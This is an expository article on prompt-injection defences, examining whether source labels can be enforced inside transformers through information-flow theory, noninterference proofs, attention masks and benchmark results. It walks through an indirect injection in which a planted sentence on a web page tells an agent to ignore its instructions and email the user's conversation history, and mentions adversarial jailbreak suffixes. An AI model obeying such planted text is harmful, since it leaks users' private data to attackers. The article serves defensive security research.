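# Can provenance labels survive through a transformer's internal computation?

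## Prompts, attention and security labels

A provenance label records which source a piece of text came from. The application that handles the text sets the label, and nothing written in the text can alter it. Such labels go back to the 1970s, when computer scientists used them to stop secret data from leaking into public files. They matter again because large language models take in trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence. These models are transformers, neural networks whose layers repeatedly mix information from different parts of the input. An application can easily label text on its way in, but it is harder to know whether the label still means anything after dozens of rounds of mixing. This matters in practice because people now let these models send email, move money and run code.

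Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a language model that can call tools such as a browser or a mailbox) to summarise a web page about last night's basketball game. The page gives the score, but an attacker has added a sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to a given address. If the agent sends the email, the attacker has succeeded in an indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in external content as if the user had given them. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same example, with the planted sentence in a search result about the Philadelphia 76ers. It compares the applications of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the processor's unrestricted setting, so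 that a stranger's text can reach private data and functions.

The application in this example fetched the page itself, so it can identify exactly which characters came from it. It can't withhold the page from the model, because the summary depends on it. The problem arises when the page and the request enter the model together.

### How text moves through a transformer

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks each one up in a table that assigns it a vector of numbers, its embedding. The token "email" gets the same embedding whether it stands in the user's request or on the web page. From then on the model holds one running vector for each token position. This is the residual stream: every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Writing $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, a typical layer does two additions:

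$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(N(x_1),\dots,N(x_i)\big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + F\big(N(x_i)\big)$$

Here $F$ is a small network that works on each position separately, and $N$ is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. Normalisation removes a label encoded in a vector's length but mostly preserves one encoded in its direction. Because layers add to the stream and don't replace it, a label written in at the start can persist to the end, though a later layer can add a vector that cancels it.

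Attention is the only step at which information passes from one position to another, so any influence of the web page on the agent's next word has to go through it. The version in nearly all language models comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The layer multiplies each normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{out}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}+M_{ij}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}+M_{im}\big)}$$

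The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns a row of scores into weights that add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole operation as a memory addressed by content, in which the weights pick out the positions whose keys match the query and the output is the weighted average of their values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key, stops the scores from growing with $d_k$ and pushing nearly all the weight onto one position.

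The causal mask $M$ is zero when position $j$ comes at or before position $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, so no position draws on text that follows it. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) works through a four-token case in which the third token has scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 and minus infinity. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.22, 0.41, 0.37 and exactly 0. The second token therefore supplies about 41% of what the third token receives at this step, whether it came from the attacker's page or from the user.

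Standard attention has no term for a token's source. The score depends on the two vectors, and the mask depends on the order of the tokens, so a word from the page and a word from the user get the same attention if they produce the same vector at the same position. In principle, every earlier token also contributes something, however little, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. A designer who wants source to matter can write it into the vectors or add a term to the score. Adding minus infinity for chosen pairs of tokens creates a hard mask, which gives them exactly zero weight. A finite term that depends on the labels of the two tokens is an attention bias, which makes the weight smaller or larger.

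Chat models get some information about source from role tags, which are special tokens that open and close each segment of the prompt. Wallace and colleagues list the usual segments as system messages from the application's developer, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs such as search results. A role tag has a key and a value like any other token, so later positions can attend to it and pick up which segment they belong to. But the model has to learn in training both to do this and to behave differently as a result, which is the aim of trained instruction hierarchies. The tag also competes in the same softmax as the planted sentence, with no special standing. And a web page can still contain the words "system message" in plain English, even if a careful application keeps out the real special tokens.

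### Labels in computer security

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Access control restricts who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program that needs your financial records to prepare a return and also sends billing data to its vendor. The program must be able to read the records, so access control can't stop it from hiding them in the billing data. Information-flow control is meant to detect such leaks by attaching a label to every piece of data and following the label through the computation.

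*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) introduced the founding model. It has a finite set of security classes, a relation $\rightarrow$ that specifies which class may flow into which, and an operator $\oplus$ that gives the class of anything computed from two classified values. If a program computes $f(a,b)$, the result has class $\underline{a}\oplus\underline{b}$, where $\underline{a}$ is the class of $a$, and the program may store it in $c$ only if $\underline{a}\oplus\underline{b}\rightarrow\underline{c}$. Denning showed that, under modest assumptions, the classes form a lattice, a partial order in which any two elements have a least upper bound, and $\oplus$ gives that bound. In one of her examples, the classes are subsets of {medical, financial, criminal}. A report that draws on a medical record and a bank record gets the class {medical, financial} and may go only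 where both kinds of data may go.

Denning wrote about secrets, but prompt injection is mostly about integrity, which concerns what may influence a result. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with the observation that integrity is the dual of confidentiality. Confidentiality policies keep information from reaching the wrong destinations, while integrity policies keep out information from the wrong sources. The same machinery therefore works for integrity, using the lattice untainted $\rightarrow$ tainted. The taint label spreads to every value computed from a tainted value, and the policy is that nothing tainted may reach an untainted variable. Sabelfeld and Myers also point out that the duality is limited, because a system can corrupt its own data by calculating wrongly, with no outsider involved. Flow labels do not catch errors of this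 kind, such as an agent misreading the basketball score.

An agent usually needs labels for both trust and secrecy. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses four labels, one for each subset of {untrusted, secret}. For example, a web page is untrusted, the user's bank balance is secret, and a message composed from the two is untrusted and secret.

Following the label is trickier than it looks. When a program copies $a$ into $b$, the flow is explicit. An implicit flow happens when $a$ only decides whether something happens to $b$. Denning illustrates the danger with a program by Fenton, here in three lines:

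```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose $a$ is tainted. It might record whether the web page contains a certain phrase, and $b$ might determine whether the agent sends an email. Suppose also that the system taints a variable whenever an assignment to it runs inside a branch that depends on tainted data. If $a$ is true, the assignment on the second line doesn't run, so $c$ stays false and untainted. The third line then sets $b$ to true, and $b$ stays untainted because $c$ is. If $a$ is false, $c$ becomes true and tainted, the assignment on the third line doesn't run, and $b$ stays false and untainted. Either way, $b$ ends up equal to $a$ but untainted. The information passed through an assignment that didn't run, so a monitor that tracks only the assignments that run will miss it. Denning's fix has the compiler insert an instruction that raises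 the label of $c$ on both paths. Half a century later, Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in CaMeL, a system that tracks labels in the software around a language model.

Information leaking through a program's choice of which instructions to run is less of a concern within a single transformer pass, because the same multiplications run whatever the text contains. Some designs that route tokens to different sub-networks are an exception. The problem returns when ordinary code branches on the model's output.

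### Noninterference and endorsement

What should a correct system of labels achieve? Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the answer that most later work uses. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the formal version as a test on the history of the machine. Let $\alpha$ be the sequence of actions so far and $a$ the next action, performed by someone in security domain $\mathrm{dom}(a)$. Then the system is secure if

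$$\mathrm{test}(\alpha, a)=\mathrm{test}\big(\mathrm{purge}(\alpha,\mathrm{dom}(a)),\,a\big)$$

where $\mathrm{test}$ gives the output that the action returns, and $\mathrm{purge}$ deletes from the history every action by a party that must not interfere with that domain. If the output changes when you strike out those actions, there was a flow.

Smith gives a form of the definition that suits programs better. If two runs of a program start in states that agree on all the protected variables, and both runs finish, their final states must agree on those variables too. Fenton's three lines fail this test because the final value of $b$ depends on whether $a$ starts true or false, whatever label $b$ has. The definition uses only the program's behaviour, not its labels, so it is a good check on any labelling scheme.

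For a language model, let $T$ be the trusted part of the prompt, $U$ and $U'$ any two untrusted texts, and $f$ the output to be protected. Noninterference then means

$$f(T,U)=f(T,U') \quad\text{for all } T,\,U,\,U'.$$

Since models usually sample their words at random, the two sides must be equal as probability distributions. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) stated such a condition for training data, where a user's answers must not depend on documents the user has no right to see. Their model meets it by using each restricted collection of documents to train only that collection's own module, and switching off the modules the user may not use. Garby and colleagues prove a slightly weaker condition for agents, in which an untrusted input may still affect whether the program finishes.

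Whether the condition is reasonable depends on the choice of $f$. If $f$ covers everything the agent writes, the condition is absurd, because a summary would have to stay the same whatever the page contained. The condition makes sense for a narrower output, such as which tools the agent calls and to whom it sends mail. The basketball page may change the words of the summary, but it should not be able to change whether the agent sends an email.

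Even the narrow version is often too strict. Suppose the user wants the date of the next game copied from the page into a calendar. The date is tainted and the calendar is trusted, so noninterference forbids the entry. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, note that most real implementations therefore include some way to relax a label. For integrity this is called endorsement, a deliberate, checked decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. (The counterpart for secrets is declassification.) The application might endorse the string after checking that it is a date and nothing else. Rushby describes the resulting policy as a diagram in which information may pass from one domain to another only through a trusted intermediary.

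A system that permits endorsement no longer satisfies noninterference, which is a large loss, at least in theory. Cecchetti and colleagues ask what weaker guarantee can replace it, and use a sealed-bid auction to show how careless endorsement fails. Bob wants to beat Alice without knowing her bid, so he submits a bid that the software computes as Alice's hidden bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. To prevent this, Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, which *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally summarizes as the rule that a value can rise in integrity only if the party that supplied it can already read it. Agents are vulnerable to the same attack. A planted instruction might get a model to copy a secret number into a field that the checker will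 approve because it has the right format.

### What it means for a label to survive

The question of whether a label survives inside a transformer contains several separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

The label is tracked if some part of the system holds a correct record of it. For the input, the system can simply keep a list of sources next to the list of tokens. It is much less clear what a correct record would be for the vectors inside the model. Denning distinguished static binding, in which a storage location has a fixed class, from dynamic binding, in which the class changes with the contents. A static label can correctly record that position 500 belongs to the user's question, but if the web page comes earlier in the prompt, the vector at that position soon contains material from the page, which the label doesn't reflect. A label that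 describes the contents has to follow Denning's $\oplus$ rule, and since attention averages over all earlier positions, one layer is enough to make everything after the page untrusted. Sabelfeld and Myers call this tendency label creep, in which taint spreads until the label no longer separates trusted data from untrusted data.

A label is readable if a simple classifier can recover it from the model's hidden states, the residual-stream vectors partway through the model. Researchers usually test this with a role probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden states to tell which role the model takes a token to have. A probe that works well shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it, or that they use it in the way the developer hoped. The probe's output may depend on what the text contains as well as where it came from, in which case an attacker can influence it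 by choosing the right words.

An enforced label limits what a token can influence, regardless of the token's content. Noninterference is the strictest kind of enforcement, and looser kinds could cap the influence without removing it. Enforcement doesn't require readability. A hard mask can keep the page from influencing a protected position, provided that no third position passes the content along, even if nothing in the vectors records where any token came from. Role tags, by contrast, may leave a clear trace in the hidden states without limiting what the planted sentence can do. A list of sources that the application keeps and the model never receives is tracked but neither readable nor enforced.

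### How researchers score defences

Few defences come with a proof, so most evidence comes from counting how often attacks succeed and how often ordinary tasks are completed. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Papers report both because an agent that refuses to open web pages would avoid any attacks in them but fail many ordinary tasks.

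AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark that measures both. It gives an agent everyday tasks with tools, grouped into suites such as banking, and plants injections in the data that the tools return. Garby and colleagues ran their own agent on the banking suite with label enforcement always on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, an ASR of about 0.15%. The agent's utility matched, within the margin of error, that of CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's utility, so an ASR is of little use without the utility measured under the same defence.

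ASR also depends on whether the attacks are adaptive. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the particular defence it faces, for example by trying thousands of wordings and keeping those that come closest to working. A benchmark with a fixed set of injections has no such attacks, so its ASR is best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Even an ASR of zero does not establish noninterference, which has to hold for every page that anyone could write.

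## The argument that a shared forward pass cannot guarantee separation

Testing can't establish noninterference, so a guarantee would have to come from a system's design. Some researchers argue that an ordinary transformer can't provide one, because trusted and untrusted text go through the same forward pass (one run of the model, from input tokens to next-word probabilities).

The argument has precedents in telephones and computer memory. In the 1960s, AT&T's network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could make free calls. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but couldn't remove the weakness while both shared a channel. Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel,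 so whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

Computers that keep programs and data in one memory have a similar weakness. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than the program has room for, and the excess overwrites nearby memory so that the processor runs the attacker's data as code. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares this shared memory to the embedding space that a transformer uses for both instructions and data. On this comparison, transformers lack an equivalent of the NX bit, a hardware flag AMD introduced in 2003 that stops the processor from running anything on a memory page marked as data.

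The NX bit is an enforced label, but attackers got around it with return-oriented programming, in which the overflowing data makes the processor run fragments of the program's own code in an order the attacker chose. The attacker's bytes still steered the program, even though the processor never executed them. An NX bit for language models might be open to a similar workaround.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers it dangerous to compare the two. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can eliminate SQL injection by sending them separately. A language model only predicts the next token and has no underlying distinction between instructions and data for a similar fix to enforce. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable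 deputy", a privileged program that outsiders can always trick into acting for them, and limit the damage it can do.

### The Inseparability Theorem

Pant and colleagues try to turn the analogy into a proof. Their Prompted Action Model consists of a vocabulary $\Sigma$, an embedding function $E$ that gives each token one vector, a set of actions, and a function $f$ that maps a sequence of vectors to probabilities over the actions. The actions include writing a word, calling a tool, refusing a request and saving something to memory. The model uses the same $E$ for both parts of its input $s\|u$, a trusted text $s$ from the developer followed by an untrusted text $u$ from the user or an attacker.

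The property they want is Semantic-Faithful Control (SFC). Let $Y(s\|u)$ be the model's probabilities over actions, and let $\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ pick out the control decisions: whether to refuse, authorise a tool, route the request under another policy or write to memory. SFC requires that

$$u\equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}\,Y(s\|u)=\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}\,Y(s\|u')$$

where $u\equiv u'$ means that the two texts have the same content as far as the task is concerned. Noninterference would demand the equality for every pair of untrusted texts, so SFC is much weaker. Pant and colleagues mostly use a narrow version of $\equiv$, in which the texts differ only in encoding. For example, one might be in base64 (a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits), use look-alike Unicode letters, or end in a meaningless string of characters.

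Their proof starts with how well anyone could tell a token's source from its vector. Let $P$ be the distribution of vectors from trusted text and $Q$ the distribution from untrusted text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of vectors, $\max_A\,[P(A)-Q(A)]$. The best possible classifier answers "trusted" inside the set $A$ with the largest gap and "untrusted" outside it. If both sources are equally likely, it is right with probability $\tfrac12P(A)+\tfrac12(1-Q(A))=\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, so its error is

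$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

The error is 50% if the two distributions are identical, 1% if their TV is 0.98, and zero only if they don't overlap at all. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, because a word like "email" has the same vector in a system prompt as in a user message. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on the tokeniser.

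### From one token to a whole sentence

Suppose the planted sentence has 20 tokens and the classifier has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. But all 20 tokens come from the same source, and a classifier designed to use this fact can pool the evidence across them.

Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, notes that the TV for a whole sequence is at least as large as the largest TV for any one element, since a classifier can always ignore the rest. If each token has a TV of 0.98, the best classifier for the sentence therefore errs at most 1% of the time. If the vectors are also independent, the inequalities in Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, imply that $1-\mathrm{TV}$ for the sentence is at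 most a product with one factor per token. Each factor is at most $\sqrt{1-0.98^2}\approx 0.2$, so the error for 20 tokens is below $10^{-14}$.

But neighbouring hidden states aren't independent, because the model computes them from much the same text. If a sentence sounds like a system message, the classifier may get all its tokens wrong together, so pooling gains little. The 1% is also an average over ordinary untrusted text, whereas an attacker can search for the rare sentence that the classifier gets wrong every time. Pant and colleagues cover this case by replacing TV with the smallest value that an attacker with a given budget can reach. They expect that value to fall as the budget grows but don't prove it.

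Even an exact measure of the error in identifying a sentence's source would not give the attack success rate, because a model can misidentify the source and still not follow the sentence, or identify it correctly and follow the sentence anyway.

### Exposure and finite coverage

The next part of the proof concerns influence. Take a position $c$ whose vector feeds into a control decision. The output of attention there splits into a trusted sum and an untrusted sum:

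$$\mathrm{out}_c=\sum_{j\in T}A_{cj}\,v_j+\sum_{j\in U}A_{cj}\,v_j$$

Softmax weights are positive, so in a standard model the second sum is always there, and untrusted text enters the computation behind the decision. Pant and colleagues add that a model without the second sum would be useless, since it couldn't respond to its input. But an agent could still be useful if it chose its tools in one pass that never includes the web page, then read the page in a separate pass used only to write the summary.

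The last part of the argument is that developers can train on only finitely many of the endless ways to encode the same content. Unless the architecture forces equivalent texts to have the same effect, there is some encoding $u^*$ on which training doesn't guarantee the right decision. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee SFC for all inputs.

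Pant and colleagues cite the adversarial suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as real examples of such failures. These suffixes are strings with no useful meaning that an optimiser finds by following the model's gradients. Appending one can make an aligned model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

### Forged marks

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It draws on language-theoretic security, which traces many vulnerabilities to how programs recognise their input. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes two common patterns in these vulnerabilities. Either the checks don't establish what the program assumes about its input, or two components interpret the same input differently. Prompt injection resembles the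 second pattern, because the application treats a page as data while the model treats a sentence in it as a command.

If a system decides what counts as a command using only the text and the model's own computation, an attacker who writes some of that text can supply whatever the decision depends on, such as a role marker, an official tone or an optimised string. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that any separator learned from content is forgeable. They want the label to arrive through an authenticated channel, and a trusted component outside the model to check it before anything runs. They also require that nothing labelled as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

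The formal theorem is weaker than it looks because it guarantees only that some attack works "with non-zero probability". A model that samples its words from a softmax gives every possible string some probability, so an unwanted tool call could occur even without an attacker. The proof sketch also assumes that an attacker can cross any learned boundary, and it doesn't estimate how hard it would be to find text that does so.

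Literal forgery is also preventable. Pant and colleagues call role tags forgeable because the tags belong to the model's vocabulary, but an application can in effect give its tags a separate channel by never converting typed text into special tokens. Finding out how often an imitation in ordinary words works requires experiments.

### Do the hidden states overlap?

The TV bound rules out perfect recovery only if trusted and untrusted vectors overlap. Pant and colleagues assume this overlap for hidden states without deriving it. They say their main result doesn't need the assumption, but the first step of its proof relies on it.

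Their evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where they compared the average hidden states of 300 system-prompt sequences and 300 user-message sequences using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the embedding layer, peaked at 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by layer 31. They read these values as overlap at every layer. But two distributions can have a small discrepancy without sharing a single point, so these values can't establish whether the distributions overlap. The two samples also contained different texts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of source from the effects of subject and style. A better test would use the same text under both labels.

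Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, give a reason to doubt the assumption. They proved that in a standard transformer with smooth components, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Because of the causal mask, the result applies to every position, not just the last.

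Suppose the application prevents outside text from producing real role tags, so that the token sequence determines each token's source. Then no hidden state can belong to both a trusted and an untrusted token, so the total variation distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero.

The label can be recovered this way in principle, but a classifier might have to reconstruct the whole prompt from tiny numerical differences. Rounding the numbers to a few bits, as many deployed models do, can make different prompts produce identical values. And if an application joins its instructions and the web page without tags, the same tokens may come from either source, and no classifier can tell which. So the shared embedding table doesn't determine whether the label is recoverable, because that depends on how the application builds the prompt.

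### Perfect recovery without enforcement

An application can avoid the recovery problem by adding the label directly to the vectors. ASIDE does this by rotating the embedding of every data token. Pant and colleagues say it provides "exactly the non-forgeable, architecture-level separation our result requires".

The results in *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) don't support this. A linear classifier trained on the model's vectors could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the embedding layer onward, so the bound on recovery error is zero at the input. Yet attacks succeeded on average 28.1% and 36% of the time on the two sets of injections in the StruQ benchmark, compared with 45.6% and 45% for models without ASIDE's rotation. None of these models was trained to resist attacks.

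ASIDE's label did affect behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, the model carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. But ASIDE sets the label only once, at the input. Attention then mixes the rotated vectors like any others, and untrusted tokens still contribute to every control decision. Pant and colleagues say that a sufficient label would have to survive every layer without attention being able to change it. Zverev and colleagues claim that ASIDE improves separation but do not claim that it guarantees it.

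The theorem does exempt three kinds of architecture:

- separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface
- hard masks or typed attention that keep untrusted positions out of control computations
- external policy engines, which make decisions about tools and memory outside the transformer

These exemptions make the theorem nearly true by definition, because they exclude every system that enforces separation and leave only those that don't guarantee it. The theorem is still useful to engineers because it rules out better training as a source of guarantees. The exempt systems aren't fully protected either. A policy engine can block a forbidden tool call, but a planted sentence can still change which permitted call the model proposes. Bhattarai and Vu, who favour such an engine, accept this and promise only that an injection can't cause a forbidden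 action.

### Would SFC forbid an ordinary injection?

Suppose one version of the basketball page gives only the score, and another adds a plain request to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The narrow version of SFC does not compare these pages because they differ in meaning. An agent can therefore satisfy the property by obeying the request every time, whether it is written in English, look-alike letters or base64.

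An agent can also violate SFC without obeying an attacker. For example, it might refuse to process any page that contains base64, which is a sensible precaution. Refusal is a control decision, so the agent makes different control decisions on two texts with the same content if only one is in base64. An agent that violates SFC is therefore not necessarily open to injection, and Pant and colleagues need more than their narrow definition to conclude that perfect injection prevention is impossible.

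They do allow a broader $\equiv$. A developer could rule that requests in web pages are never relevant to the task, which would make the two basketball pages equivalent, and SFC would then forbid the injection. If all untrusted texts count as equivalent, SFC becomes noninterference for control decisions. Between these extremes, someone must decide which parts of a page matter. A user who asks an agent to install a program may want it to follow the instructions on the download page. Cases like this motivate a separate impossibility argument based on contextual integrity, the idea that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the setting.

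### "Not guaranteed" and "fails in practice"

In the last step of their proof, Pant and colleagues start from the claim that a defence cannot guarantee the right decision on $u^*$ and conclude that its decision there is wrong. This doesn't follow. A network trained on a thousand sums might add every pair of numbers correctly, even though those sums don't prove that it does. Someone might prove it another way, such as by analysing the weights. That would be very hard for a model with billions of weights, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

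Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks still changed the length and wording of the replies, which the researchers take as evidence that untrusted text reaches the computation. They acknowledge that these changes don't violate SFC, since the decision to refuse stayed the same.

Defences inside the shared computation can also differ widely in how well they work. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an attention bias for each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer). Because the biases were finite, untrusted tokens kept some weight in every head. They trained other language models to write injections against the defended and undefended versions. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 10% against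 the defended one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99% and 1%.

Shilov and colleagues don't claim that the defense provides a guarantee. An attack that could use the weights of GPT-OSS-20B still reached a 50% success rate against the defended model. It needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model, a substantial but not prohibitive increase.

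## Cutting attention to untrusted text: exact noninterference and its price

A hard mask removes all attention weight from untrusted tokens, whereas a finite attention bias leaves some on every one. If a hard mask covers the right pairs of positions at every layer, a transformer satisfies noninterference exactly, and the proof is short. However, the protected positions then receive no information from the untrusted text, including any the user wanted.

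Ordinary language models already guarantee noninterference in one case. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that attention only moves information forwards. A web page placed after the system prompt therefore can't change any of the system prompt's vectors. But the answer comes after both, so the web page can still affect it.

### Proof by induction over layers

Let $U$ be the positions of an untrusted span and $O$ all other positions. Suppose that in every head of every layer, $M_{ij}=-\infty$ whenever $i$ is in $O$ and $j$ is in $U$. If we run the model twice, with the same tokens in $O$ but two different texts of equal length in $U$, then every vector in $O$ is the same in both runs, at every layer.

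Before the first layer, the vector at an outside position depends only on its token and, in some models, its position number. Both are the same in the two runs. Now suppose that the outside vectors agree after some number of layers. In the next layer, attention at an outside position $i$ gives

$$\mathrm{out}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in O}\exp(s_{ij})\,v_j}{\sum_{m\in O}\exp(s_{im})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, including the causal mask. The span has dropped out of both sums because $\exp(-\infty)=0$. Everything that remains comes from outside vectors, which agree by assumption, so $\mathrm{out}_i$ agrees too. Normalisation and the small network $F$ work on each position separately, so they preserve the agreement. The outside vectors therefore agree after this layer as well, and by induction after the last one.

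Attention must exclude the span from the softmax denominator as well as the numerator. If a programmer computes the ordinary softmax and then sets the span's weights to zero without rescaling the others, the span's keys still affect the denominator, which scales everything an outside position receives. Information therefore leaks from the span even though none of its values enter the sum.

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves the single-layer step differently. It adds coordinates to the queries and keys that make the attention weights on marked positions zero, so the content there doesn't affect the layer's output at other positions.

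The proof also covers an answer of many words. The first word comes from an outside position, so its probabilities don't depend on the span. Once the model has sampled that word, it joins $O$, and the same argument applies to the next word as long as the mask covers each new position. The proof holds whatever text the span contains, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for better wording. Real software can achieve this too. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that a mask applied while the model is running passed tests of exactness on ten models.

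### Length, rounding and other channels

The proof compares texts of equal length. If an attacker makes a page one token longer, every later token shifts by one position. Most models use the distance between tokens when computing attention, so the user's question may attend differently to the system prompt. The page's length therefore leaks, although its content stays hidden.

This leak is small, at about 12 bits, because for a fixed trusted text, a page of at most 4,000 tokens can produce at most 4,000 different sets of outside vectors. That isn't enough to encode an instruction, though an attacker could try different lengths until one changed a close decision. An application can close the leak by padding every page to the same length, or by giving later segments position numbers that don't depend on the page. Parallel Context Windows, an earlier method that Metinov and Arziev (2026) cite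 in *Glance*, restarts the numbering in each segment.

Exact equality also requires deterministic arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. When Metinov and Arziev processed several queries together, their model's probabilities changed by 0.002 on average. Such changes can flip a choice between two nearly equal options and make a correct mask look faulty, even though the wording of the page didn't cause them.

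The last condition is that no channel other than attention connects the positions. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts, so a token from the page can take the place of a token from the user. Some compressed models round the vectors of the whole sequence using one scale, which depends on the largest number at any position. In both cases the page can change vectors outside the page even though its attention weight is zero.

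### The path through the user's question

Suppose a prompt contains a system message, then data from a web page, then the user's question, and the model writes its answer at the end. If only the answer is blocked from attending to the data, the data can still influence it through the question, which comes after the data and can attend to it, because the answer attends to the question.

For a simplified example, ignore normalisation and let each value be the vector itself. If the question gives the data a weight of 0.4 in the first layer, and the answer gives the question a weight of 0.5 in the second, then the answer receives $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ of the data's vector. To close this path, the mask has to cover the question as well:

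| Position doing the reading | System | Data | User | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | allowed | comes later | comes later | comes later |
| Data | allowed | allowed | comes later | comes later |
| User | allowed | blocked | allowed | comes later |
| Answer | allowed | blocked | allowed | allowed |

The causal mask already blocks attention in the cells marked "comes later". Data positions can still attend to the system message, but this doesn't affect integrity because no position outside the data attends to the result.

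An indirect path can carry a whole instruction. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, placed an extra "gist" token after each instruction and stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction. They had ChatGPT compare answers from LLaMA-7B with and without this mask. On instructions absent from the training data, the masked model won 49.7% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. A model that never received the instruction won 25.4%.

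Mu and colleagues trained their model to use this path, and an ordinary model may pass less information through it. But a guarantee can't rely on that, so the mask also has to cover tokens such as a line break or the role tag that closes the data segment. In some designs, the indirect path is the main one. For example, in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025), ordinary tokens attend only within their own sentence and to gist tokens, so information from earlier sentences reaches them only through the gist tokens.

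*LEAP* (2026) describes a mask that does close the indirect paths, though its purpose is to speed up diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once, and not to provide security. The method requires a prediction for each position that doesn't depend on the words already proposed for that position. The mask therefore hides those words from the position making the prediction, along with the other predicting positions, which attend to those words and could pass on information about them.

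*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) extends the idea to five levels of trust: system, user, tool, document and web. Its theorem is that a token can't affect the final vector of any token with higher trust, and the proof is again an induction over layers. However, the mask printed in the paper is backwards. It stops web tokens from attending to the system prompt but lets system-level tokens attend to web tokens. This would help keep the system prompt secret, but it wouldn't protect the model's instructions.

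Reversing the inequality would fix the theorem but change very little. If the prompt is ordered system, user, web, the causal mask already blocks every pair that the corrected rule would block. The answer isn't protected either, because generated tokens inherit the lowest trust level that came before them, so an answer written after a web page counts as web text and is allowed to attend to the page.

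Gupta also reports replacing 20 of the 32 decoder layers in Llama-3-8B, but the induction needs all 32. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the system blocked all 346 attack prompts in its tests, and that result is evidence about those prompts only. The system roughly doubled the response time, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

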